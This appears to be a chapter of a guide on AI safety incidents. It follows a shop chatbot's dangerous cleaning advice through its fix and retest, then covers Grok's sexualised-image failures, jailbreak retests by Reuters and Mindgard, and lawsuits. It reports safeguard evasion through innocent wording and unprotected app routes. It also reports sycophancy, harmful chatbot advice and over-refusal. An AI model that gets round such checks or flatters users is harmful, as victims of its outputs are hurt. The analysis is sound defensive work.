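OpenAI's May 2026 tests come close to a published check for over-blocking. The company compared ordinary chats with and without safety summaries and found that quality was broadly comparable and users had no meaningful preference. This is reassuring about everyday use, but a preference test can easily miss a fault that few users see, such as a needless refusal in one ordinary chat out of 1,000.

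In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary of an earlier conversation could make ChatGPT cautious with someone who had done nothing to cause it, and that person might not know why. A company that uses such summaries should let people see and contest them.

Users can report over-blocking only if they know it has happened. Unlike a vague apology from the chatbot, a message such as "our safety filter stopped this reply; tell us if that was a mistake" gives them a reason for the refusal and a way to object. The shop's reporting form already lists "refused a harmless request" alongside dangerous advice, so both kinds of report reach the same staff member.

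### People who relied on what was removed

A limit can hurt the people it is meant to protect. After Character.AI closed its chat to teenagers, users posted about their grief and frustration across Reddit, according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025), a summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. One teenager wrote of crying for days. A teenager who spoke to the newspaper had used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available. Mental health professionals warned that suddenly losing access could itself be stressful for dependent users. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing the company, welcomed the limit but shared that concern. She added that the company had kept the design features that make adults dependent too.

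*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examined 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions and similar chatbots. Some users accepted limits for younger people and wanted companies to block sexual content, but objected to losing emotional support and creative play as well. One described losing an app that had helped them manage their mental health. Another left a platform because it asked for a face scan, which they feared could expose their identity.

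The study also contains evidence for strict limits. One user reported that a character continued a sexual scene after the user said they were underage, and another had a panic attack when a chatbot's website was down. People who post about chatbots on Reddit may be unusually attached to them. The study also used a language model to judge from each post's text whether a teenager had probably written it. The accounts show how a limit can affect someone, but not how many people it affects.

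In response, Character.AI apologised, gave users time to download their chats, and worked with the support services Koko and ThroughLine. It also consulted teenagers through the nonprofit ConnectSafely on how to announce the change. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said the decision itself had not been very hard, because the company had seen teenagers use the chatbots for hours at a time or steer towards restricted subjects.

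The objection is a stronger argument against a sudden cut-off than against the limit itself. If a product makes some teenagers so dependent that losing it causes grief, leaving it open will make more of them dependent. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, told the *Journal* that difficulty logging off meant the technology had worked as designed. Character.AI gave 27 days' notice and lowered the daily allowance during that period, which was better than an overnight closure. A longer period might have been kinder to heavy users, but it would have kept children in conversations that the company already thought might harm them.

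When the danger is immediate, a company may have to remove a feature first and help its users afterwards. It can still tell them what has changed, let them keep their data, and direct them to something that serves the same need. For people who used a chatbot for emotional support, a link to a help page is a poor substitute. A service staffed by people is better, but it may not be available at all hours, and constant availability was one reason they used the chatbot.

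### Loosening a limit again

Companies impose limits in a hurry, and the people harmed by an unnecessary limit seldom take part in the meetings where staff could remove it. Each limit should therefore have an owner and a review date from the start. At the review, the owner should have to justify the decision, whether it is to keep the limit or to loosen it.

The team that gains from more use should not decide alone to loosen a limit. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released a sycophantic update despite testers' concerns, partly because of figures on daily return visits. A product manager can propose loosening a limit, but someone responsible for safety, at least as senior as the person who imposed it, should approve the change in writing.

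| Limit | Evidence needed | Who decides | First trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter threshold | Reviewers have read cases that the new setting would let through | Head of safety | No live change at first, then about 1% of users |
| Session length | Test conversations beyond the proposed cap show no rise in failures | Head of safety | A slightly longer cap for about 5% of users |
| Tool permission | Staff have approved a long run of similar requests without changes, and a test restore has worked | The system's owner and whoever would lose the data | Small, reversible actions |
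| Age rule or withdrawn feature | Independent research on the people affected, and an age check with a known error rate | Top management, after outside advice | Adults first, or a narrower feature without the part that caused harm |

These sizes are starting points, and a trial also has to be large enough to reveal the harm. In the earlier example, switching from the strict setting to the lenient one would let through 150 more harmful conversations per million. Dividing 3 by this rate gives the 20,000 conversations a team needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these extra harmful conversations. But a live trial of that size would let through about three harmful conversations that the strict setting would have stopped.

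A shadow trial avoids this. The strict setting keeps blocking while the software records what the lenient setting would have done. If both settings belong to the same filter, they will disagree on about 183 of the 20,000 conversations, three harmful and 180 harmless. One person can read those in a day or two and see what the company would gain and lose. At 2,000 questions a week, the shop would need ten weeks to collect the 20,000 conversations.

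Shadow trials don't work for a session cap, because nobody knows how a conversation would have continued past the cap. It is better to raise the cap in small steps, as Microsoft did when it went from five exchanges to six. The team should write down beforehand what result would end the trial, so that nobody can explain away a bad result once users enjoy the longer sessions.

A company that has withdrawn a feature from children needs evidence that the danger has passed before it restores the feature, even in a trial with a few thousand of them. That evidence should come from elsewhere, such as independent studies of a safer design. Without it, the limit should stay.

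The shop turns on its filter at the strict setting, removes the emergency line from the prompt and assigns the web manager to lead a review in ten weeks. Until then, an employee reads every reply the filter blocks, to answer the customer and to see how often the chatbot was right.

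## Testing whether the fix holds

The shop now has a new prompt and a filter, and each did well when staff tried it alone. Before they close report 4127, they need to test the two together in the product customers use. Someone who didn't write the fix should choose at least some of the tests, because the people who wrote it will tend to try the cases they already had in mind.

### What to retest

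A retest starts with the reported conversation, then covers other wordings, other languages, every place where people can use the product, and harmless requests that resemble the dangerous one. The shop's results below are invented.

| Test | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation in report 4127, on the website | 300 | No dangerous reply |
| The 20 questions that staff had set aside, on the website | 2,000 | No dangerous reply |
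| The same 20 questions in Polish | 2,000 | 9 dangerous replies, because the filter had learned only from English examples |
| The same 20 questions in the phone app | 2,000 | 2 dangerous replies, because the app's code skipped the filter |
| 40 harmless questions about cleaning | 1,000 | 959 good answers, compared with 969 before the filter |
| 8 questions from people who had already mixed products | 200 | 166 replies with correct first aid, compared with 197 before the filter |

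Someone who reran only the reported conversation would have closed the case after the first row. A fix can pass that test even if it blocks only the reported wording. Suppose three of the 57 customers who got the bad advice had phrased their question like the one in report 4127, and staff had blocked that phrasing. The reported conversation would be safe on every rerun, but customers who asked like the other 54 would still be in danger. Running one question 300 times measures how much its answers vary, not how the system answers untested questions. For the same reason, 20 questions run 100 times each are weaker evidence than 2,000 different questions.

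The last row shows a regression that staff might easily have missed. A good first-aid reply names both bleach and acid to explain that they release chlorine when combined, and the filter sometimes misclassified this warning as advice to mix them.

An unprotected route, such as the phone app, matters more when users seek out the harmful output than when they get it by accident. Users don't open the shop's app to get bad advice about bleach, so staff can estimate the danger from the app's share of questions. But people who want a forbidden image will move to whichever route still produces it, so blocking deliberate misuse on the website but not in the app does little to prevent it.

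Testing continues after release. The shop's chatbot gave the dangerous advice to 57 customers in 21 days, about 2.7 a day. If the fix removed 90% of these cases, one would still occur about every four days, and staff would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one within 11 days. Eleven days without a case are good evidence of a 90% cut, as long as traffic stays the same and staff search the logs for bad replies. Showing a 99% cut takes about 110 days without a case.

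A drop in complaints is much weaker evidence, because fewer people may be using the feature, and people who hear nothing back, like CCDH's testers after their 20 reports, may stop complaining. Staff should also run a few test questions through the live product every day, because a later update can bring back old instructions, as one did with Grok in July 2025.

### Grok's image editor

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes three ways to use Grok. The @Grok account replies to public posts on X, "Grok on X" is a private chat within X, and a standalone app and website work without X. The @Grok account gained image editing in spring 2025. That July, xAI introduced an image model that was better at preserving a person's face.

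On 23 and 24 December 2025, the companies added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures of other people. The button sent users to the standalone website, where Grok edited the picture. The companies said they began investigating on 28 December, when they learned that people were using Grok to make sexual images of real people without their consent. They said "adversarial users" had got past the safeguards with innocent-sounding words.

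Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk posted a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. They used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

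CCDH classified 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, which implied just over three million sexualised images of men, women and children in 11 days. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which CCDH estimated a total of more than 23,000. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000.

The estimates differ partly because CCDH included men and children, and counted any picture of someone in swimwear or underwear. Neither definition required evidence that the person had not consented, which nobody can tell from an image alone. But both estimates were very high. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) cites an analysis by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour from @Grok over 24 hours, compared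 with an average of 79 an hour for the five other leading sites.

The companies announced their fixes in stages. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes the first announcement, a post from Grok. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes the last two, which X's safety team made together.

| January 2026 | Announcement | What it left open |
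|---|---|---|
| By the 3rd | Grok had "lapses in safeguards", and urgent fixes were under way | Everything, since the post named no change that anyone could test |
| 8th to 9th | Only paying subscribers could make or edit images | Subscribers could make the same images as before |
| 14th | The Grok account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers | Grok's own app and website |
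| 14th | In countries where such images are illegal, nobody could generate them through the Grok account or Grok on X | Other countries, and Grok's own app and website |

Limiting access to subscribers considerably reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, had found people in "minimal attire" in more than half of the images it sampled from late December. By 13 and 14 January, the share was close to 10%. Most of this fall came before X announced the block on editing real people.

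The limit did little to stop people who already paid. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photos users had turned into explicit images, told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her were verified. A spokesperson for Britain's prime minister said the change turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, objected that payment details might help identify offenders afterwards but did not change what the model would produce.

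X's announcement of 14 January covered only Grok's public account and the chat inside X. At launch, the "Edit Image" button took people from X to a website that the announcement did not mention, so a careful reader could have guessed that the problem would continue there.

Conger and colleagues found that Grok's app and website still let people make sexual content in private. Even on X, the fix depended partly on how a request was worded. Grok now ignored most requests to put women in bikinis, but it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

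Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. That share is less damning than it sounds, because Grok offered adult content as a feature and the count would include sexual images of invented people. The more important finding was that users could avoid the restrictions by using Grok's website or its image tool, Grok Imagine.

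Desmarais also reports that on 20 January Grok refused a request from Euronews for a sexual image, with a message that xAI had blocked such content. A single refusal is weak evidence that the fix works, and a chatbot's description of its own safeguards is even weaker evidence. Malaysia and the Philippines nevertheless acted on the announcement and lifted their blocks on Grok, while the European Commission said it would assess the changes first.

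### Reuters' retest

Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, published on 3 February, reports the best-documented outside test. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the details. Nine reporters in Britain and the United States gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked it to show them in sexual or humiliating poses. They invented stories in which the person in the photo had not consented, but did not ask for nudity or sex acts. Using their own photos let them test for a serious harm without creating new victims.

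Between 14 and 16 January, the reporters gave Grok 55 prompts, and it produced sexualised images for 45 of them. In 31 of those 45 cases, they had warned it that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, they tried 43 more prompts, and Grok complied with 29.

The rate therefore fell from 82% to 67%, which looks like progress. To check whether chance could explain the fall, one can combine the rounds, in which Grok complied with 74 of 98 prompts, or 75.5%. Dividing the difference between the two rates by its standard error gives

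**z = (0.818 − 0.674) ÷ √[0.755 × 0.245 × (1/55 + 1/43)] ≈ 0.144 ÷ 0.0875 ≈ 1.64**

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10, meaning that two rounds of this size would differ by at least this much about one time in ten even if Grok had not changed. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 32 percentage points to a rise of 3. By the formula for sizing a test of a prompt change, Reuters would have needed about 140 prompts in each round for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size.

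The calculation also treats every prompt as an independent trial. In at least one case, a reporter made several requests about the same colleague in one conversation, so an answer may depend on the previous one. This makes chance an even more likely explanation.

Reuters did not say whether the second batch of prompts repeated the first. If the later prompts were more extreme, Grok might have refused more of them without any change to its safeguards. If they were milder, the results could understate any real improvement. X announced its block on the day the first round began, so the test has no clean measurement from before the fix. Reuters said it could not tell whether the lower rate came from changes to the model or policy or from randomness.

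The second result is still unacceptable. Allowing for chance, 29 out of 43 is consistent with a true rate of about 53% to 80% on prompts like these. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined every time when the reporters gave them the same or nearly the same prompts.

Refusals need as much scrutiny as failures. Grok did not produce the requested images in 24 cases, but it called the request inappropriate in only seven of them. In others it gave no answer, showed a generic error or made pictures of different people. A tester who counts every missing image as a success may mistake a server fault for a working safeguard. Testers can avoid this by recording refusals, errors and wrong images separately, and by repeating any run that ended in an error.

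X and xAI did not answer questions about whether they had changed anything between the rounds. xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies", the same automated message it had sent Desmarais about the AI Forensics findings. Reuters did find a clear improvement in Grok's public account, which was posting far fewer sexualised images than before.

### What regulators have concluded

The clearest conclusion so far came in June 2026, when the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the companies had put in place several layers of safeguards but had not shown that they were effective. It therefore declared its complaint well founded and still unresolved. Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reports that the commissioner had recommended suspending the tool until safeguards were ready.

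X and xAI disagreed with the findings, saying that they were taking all reasonable steps and that users were primarily responsible for what they generated. The companies made commitments in response to the recommendations, although BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* notes that xAI accepted only some of the recommendations.

X told the commissioner that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a similar count for the standalone app and website. Without such a count, xAI cannot show that its safeguards reduced the harm there, where outside testers had found the gap.

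The images were also slow to disappear. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website that June, along with public guides to evading the restrictions. Some of the images may have been older than the restrictions, in which case they are evidence of poor removal but do not show that Grok could still make them.

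According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, planned its own audit of X and of Grok on X for February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. Ofcom had already decided that xAI itself fell outside its investigation.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, reports that under certain conditions, accounts that had not passed an age check could still see pornography on X. X changed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. This gap was not directly connected to the Grok reports, and Ofcom has since narrowed the case to illegal content, on which it has not yet ruled.

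The European Commission's investigation, which opened on 26 January, also had no outcome by early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that X had published three annual reports on the risks of its service without mentioning Grok. She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X or closely related to it. Like the January repair, the reports did not cover everything X's users could access.

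### Later tests of ChatGPT and Grok

In June 2026, the British security company Mindgard said that simple, innocent-looking prompts could make ChatGPT produce sexual and violent images. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) summarises the BBC's report and OpenAI's response. OpenAI said it had investigated "this trend" and introduced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt", on top of several existing layers of protection.

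OpenAI reportedly acted only after journalists asked about the flaw, and the researchers said they soon bypassed the fix. OpenAI's quoted response includes no dates or before-and-after success rates, so it neither confirms nor refutes either claim. Outsiders cannot tell whether the new safeguards stopped a whole class of prompts or only the examples the company had seen.

In July, Mindgard told Axios that the same technique worked on Grok. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports that Grok refused every time Axios journalists tried the prompt. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts could eventually succeed and supplied a video demonstrating the flaw.

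Both could be right, because by the formula for reproducing a failure, a prompt that works once in 20 attempts will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. Mindgard sells AI security and benefits from alarming findings, so a count of its attempts and successes would be more persuasive than a video. Grok's developer, now called SpaceXAI, did not respond to Axios.

A developer that fixes such a flaw should share the details privately with its competitors so they can test for it before attackers do. It should also ask the researchers to attack the fix before announcing it.

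Common Sense Media's October 2026 verdict on ChatGPT for Teens covers the whole product. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that the nonprofit tested the chatbot extensively and found that it failed in five key areas. The same group had earlier judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. These findings are compatible because a product can improve and still fall short of the group's standards.

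For the same reason, the verdict does not contradict the large percentage improvements OpenAI has published, which are relative to an earlier version. The verdict came three weeks before OpenAI announced its limits on weapons information for teenagers, so it cannot show whether those limits work. Common Sense Media could find out by repeating the prompts on accounts with the same ages and comparing the number of failures.

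### Announced changes and proven ones

The Grok restrictions received unusual scrutiny, but for most AI incidents the public record consists of news reports about what someone said or did in response. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three public incident collections, with one news article per entry. They used a language model to extract the responses and classified 6,893 entries. The responses came from regulators, courts and others as well as the companies involved.

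The scheme starts with a list of risk controls from MIT and adds four categories for responses the list did not cover: corrective and restrictive actions; legal, regulatory and enforcement actions; financial, economic and market controls; and avoidance and denial. It has 32 subcategories, and one entry can have several labels.

| Collection | Labels | Labels in the four added categories | Share |
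|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 4,218 | 1,556 | 36.9% |
| AIAAIC, a collection of AI incidents and controversies | 4,500 | 1,670 | 37.1% |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | 15,276 | 6,403 | 41.9% |

Depending on the collection, 77% to 81% of classified entries had at least one label from the added categories. Standard lists of safeguards therefore miss much of what happens after an incident. Limiting Grok's image tool to subscribers would presumably count as a restriction, and "Legacy Media Lies" as denial. According to Popchanovska and colleagues, denial can prolong harm by delaying information that regulators and the public need.

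The study cannot show how often a change worked, because it can give a company's promise the same label as a completed measure. Popchanovska and colleagues also did not check whether anyone carried out the responses or whether they reduced harm, which they leave to later research. A useful next step would be to draw a random sample of announced repairs and repeat the test that exposed each failure. Even 100 retests would give a rough estimate of the share of repairs that hold, which nobody can get from press statements.

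### Fixed, reduced or still open

As with a trial of a looser limit, a company should decide what counts as fixed before it sees the results of the retest.

| Verdict | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Failures are below a rate set in advance for every group of wordings, every language and every route. Harmless requests do about as well as before, and live monitoring has run long enough to confirm the result. | None of the repairs to image tools described above |
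| Reduced | The same measurement before and after shows a fall too large to be chance, but failures continue or some routes remain untested. | Sexualised images in Grok's public replies by mid-January 2026 |
| Still open | The failure remains common on any route that people can use, or the company has announced a change without evidence that it works. | Grok's website and app in January 2026; ChatGPT's image flaw after OpenAI's statement |

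The acceptable failure rate depends on the harm. A shop might tolerate one rude answer in 1,000, but a single confirmed sexual image of a child should reopen the case. A verdict of "fixed" applies only to the version that staff tested. A company that publishes the verdict should give the number of attempts and failures for each route, before and after the change. Readers could then calculate the failure rates themselves, as they could from Reuters' figures.

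The shop's staff add Polish examples to the filter, connect it to the phone app and train it to let warnings through. They then repeat all six tests, replacing the 20 questions they have already used with new ones. The results are good, but for now the staff record the failure as reduced rather than fixed. If the logs contain no dangerous reply by the review in ten weeks, the shop will have good evidence that it has cut the original rate of such replies by about 98%, and the web manager can mark report 4127 as fixed.

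## Who answers for the failure

One of the three customers who breathed in fumes missed two days' work and has asked the shop to pay the lost wages. The online sales manager replies that a software supplier built the chatbot. The supplier blames the shop's prompt, and the developer points to the instruction in its terms of use to check what the model writes. All three may be right, but the customer still doesn't know whether anyone will pay the wages.

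The dispute mixes up three questions:

- **Who decided?** The sales manager approved the prompt and skipped the safety test.
- **Who must repair it?** The shop can rewrite its prompt, the supplier can change the surrounding code, and only the developer can retrain the model.
- **Who owes the customer an explanation, and perhaps money?** The shop does, because it offered the chatbot to its customers.

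Companies often treat who must repair a failure, who should pay the customer, and who ultimately bears the cost as one question. If the supplier's code caused the failure, the supplier has to repair it, but the customer has never dealt with the supplier and may not know its name. The shop the customer used can pay them now and argue with the supplier later about who bears the cost.

### How responsibility gets lost

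The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, outsiders struggle to tell who is responsible for the result. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software, which large teams build partly from other people's code. She added that people treat bugs as inevitable and blame the computer, and that companies claim ownership of their software but disclaim liability for it.

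At the shop, a better prompt, filter or test could have prevented the harm on its own. The person responsible for each can therefore say that the customer would have been safe if a colleague had done better. That is a poor excuse, because all of them can use it at once. The shop should hold each person accountable for their own part, without trying to divide up the blame.

Blame can also fall too heavily on one person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares some human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. These operators have little control over an automated system but take the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly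 by hand at an altitude where they had little practice doing so. The pilots made mistakes, but blaming only them ignores how automation had left them unprepared.

Both ideas help in judging xAI's explanations for Grok's failures.

| Explanation | What supports it | Who is missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| An employee made an unauthorised edit (May 2025) | Someone did change the prompt | Whoever let one person change a live prompt alone |
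| An update brought back old instructions (July 2025) | xAI's ablations | Whoever approved the update, and whoever should have been watching overnight |
| "Adversarial users" got past the safeguards (January 2026) | People did ask for sexual images of strangers | Whoever approved the "Edit Image" button and judged the safeguards good enough |

The employee chose to make the edit and had the power to make it, so they were not a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense. xAI may have been right to blame them. But xAI's explanation covers only who made the change, and xAI controlled the review process that the employee got around.

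The July failure at xAI, which old code caused, is a better example of the problem of many hands. Nobody had to intend it. One person could have written the instructions months earlier, another could have left them in place, and a third could have approved an update without knowing that it would bring them back. Saying that code caused the failure is accurate, but it doesn't identify anyone readers could question.

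Users who asked Grok to undress strangers deserve blame, but they did not control how it responded. When similar requests succeed on one product and fail on its competitors, as they did in Reuters' test, the company behind the first should explain the difference. OpenAI also pointed to a user's conduct when it told a court in November 2025 that misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents were suing the company.

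Employees who approve an agent's actions are more likely to become moral crumple zones, people who take the blame for failures they had little control over. Someone who approves requests from habit will sooner or later approve a harmful one, and their name will be in the log as the approver. Before blaming them, the company should ask whether they could see what the agent was about to do, had time to read it and could refuse without getting into trouble. If approvers have rejected none of the last 1,000 requests, the company should add a few harmless but obviously wrong ones to see if they notice.

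### A working division of duties

A company can prevent much of this confusion if, before launch, it names one owner each for the prompt, the filters and the launch decision. An owner has to know what is running, be able to change it and have time for the job. Without that time and power, the owner is only someone to blame when the system fails. Each owner also needs a deputy for nights and holidays.

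Somebody else must be able to stop a release. That person should not earn a bonus from the launch or report to the executive who wants it. Any more senior manager who overrules them should do so in writing. A tester who can only say that a model feels wrong has much less power, as OpenAI's staff found with the GPT-4o update.

| Duty | At the model developer | At the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Owns its own standing instructions and any text its code adds | Owns its own prompt and keeps old versions |
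| Filters | Owns the built-in filters and tells deployers what they miss | Owns any extra filters and checks that every app uses them |
| Launch decision | An executive approves each model version | A manager approves each change of model or prompt |
| Stopping a release | A safety lead can block a launch or order a rollback | The employee on duty can switch the product off |
| Overruled warnings | Records testers' and researchers' concerns | Records concerns from support staff and customers |
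| Telling people | Warns every deployer that uses the faulty version | Warns its customers and reports the fault to the developer |

Responsibility depends on who controls each part. If the shop trains the model further on its own product reviews, it takes on some of the developer's duties, because it has changed behaviour that the developer tested. If the supplier writes the prompt and the shop cannot edit it, the supplier must answer for the prompt, though the shop still decides whether to offer the chatbot.

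Small deployers usually accept a developer's standard contract, so they can't negotiate much. They can still choose a supplier that offers a fixed model version, advance notice of changes, an emergency phone number and logs kept for longer than a typical complaint lasts. The contract should also state who pays if a customer has a valid claim.

The last safeguard is a record of warnings that managers decided not to act on. At the shop, an entry for the support worker's message of 19 February could have looked like this:

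| Part of the entry | What the shop could have written |
|---|---|
| Warning | The chatbot "says yes to everything". Support worker, 19 February, three chats attached. |
| Decision | Keep the prompt. Online sales manager. |
| Reason | Sales are up, and no customer has complained. |
| What would change the decision | One dangerous answer in a random sample of 300 chats about stains |
| Next review | 26 February |

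In three weeks, the chatbot answered about 6,000 questions about stains and gave the dangerous advice to 57 customers, a rate of about 1 in 105 answers. A sample of 300 chats would have had about a 94% chance of containing at least one such answer. Even if the sales manager was wrong on 19 February, checking such a sample could have revealed the mistake a week later.

A written record of warnings preserves the company's own account of why its decision seemed reasonable. Lawyers may object that the record helps anyone who sues, and it can, but the support worker's message is already in the team chat and colleagues remember it. Staff may also misuse the record by filing every vague worry to protect themselves, so someone should combine duplicates and ask for an example with each entry.

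### What courts have decided

The clearest ruling on a company's duty to its customers came from a dispute over a small discount on Air Canada tickets. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the date on their ticket. It also linked to a page on the site which said that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the discount afterwards, but Air Canada refused.

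Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this argument, finding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answer accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

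The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada gave it no details of how the chatbot worked, so the case is also a weak guide to disputes about how a company trained a model. But the tribunal didn't need those details to decide that the airline owed its customer money. The same reasoning would help the shop's customer, who relied on advice from the shop's own website.

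The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the claim. Warnings are a weaker defence when someone follows a chatbot's advice and gets hurt, especially if the company also advertises the product as reliable.

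When the first of the best-known lawsuits over chatbot-related deaths ended in a settlement, no court had held a developer liable in any of them. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue, including claims that the app's design was defective. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. At this point in a case, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

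In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not publish the terms, and the cases did not establish whether the chatbot caused the deaths. Character.AI's bankruptcy makes it harder for anyone with a remaining claim to collect, since American bankruptcy law normally pauses lawsuits against a bankrupt company and claimants have to share what is left.

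The claims in the ChatGPT cases are still allegations. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated lawsuits, one of which concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told the broadcaster KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*) that ChatGPT had made his son believe that a person of his character was going to suffer. He said the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a good life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

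A filter that looks for talk of suicide would probably miss a conversation about Greek philosophy, so the father's lawyers can argue that OpenAI's safeguards were too narrow. OpenAI could reply that nobody can foresee harm from such a conversation. The court will also have to decide how much the conversations contributed to the death, which may have had several causes.

Other suits concern medical advice. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman who died in 2026 allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's bad advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs.

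Google faces a similar lawsuit over Gemini, filed in March 2026 by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who died by suicide. The father alleges that the chatbot drew his son into a delusion, but his complaint, like those in the ChatGPT suits, is one side's account. Google said that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline.

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had sued in June, so courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims. The eight states mainly argue that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

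A family suing an AI company has to connect a particular conversation to a particular injury, while a state can focus on whether the company's public statements were true. If a company announces that it has fixed a problem and outsiders can still reproduce it a week later, a state could cite the announcement as another false claim of safety. Companies therefore have a practical reason to state the limits of a fix when they announce it.

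| Case | Stage | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt against Air Canada | Ruling, February 2024 | This company had to pay for its chatbot's wrong answer |
| Walters against OpenAI | Ruling, May 2025 | This false answer did not amount to defamation |
| Garcia against Character.AI and Google | Early ruling, May 2025, then settlement, January 2026 | The claims could proceed, but no court decided whether the companies were liable |
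| 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI | Allegations | Nothing yet |
| Nine state suits against OpenAI | Allegations | Nothing yet |
| Gavalas against Google | Allegations | Nothing yet |

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A person who suffers injury, property damage or medically recognised psychological harm can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. They must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

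This should help with the problem of many hands, because the claimant doesn't have to find out which employee made the mistake. Several companies can be liable for the same damage, including the maker of a faulty component, and the claimant can recover the full amount from any one of them. A company that sells somebody else's software under its own name can count as the manufacturer. If the shop puts its own brand on the chatbot, it might have to compensate the customer and then seek the money from its supplier.

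Under the older rules, a manufacturer could often defend itself by showing that the defect did not exist when it released the product. The new directive removes that defence if the manufacturer still controls the software and the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Suppose a supplier learns in March that its filter misses dangerous advice in Polish but does not fix the filter. If a customer follows such advice in June and gets hurt, the supplier can't escape liability by arguing that the filter met the previous year's standards.

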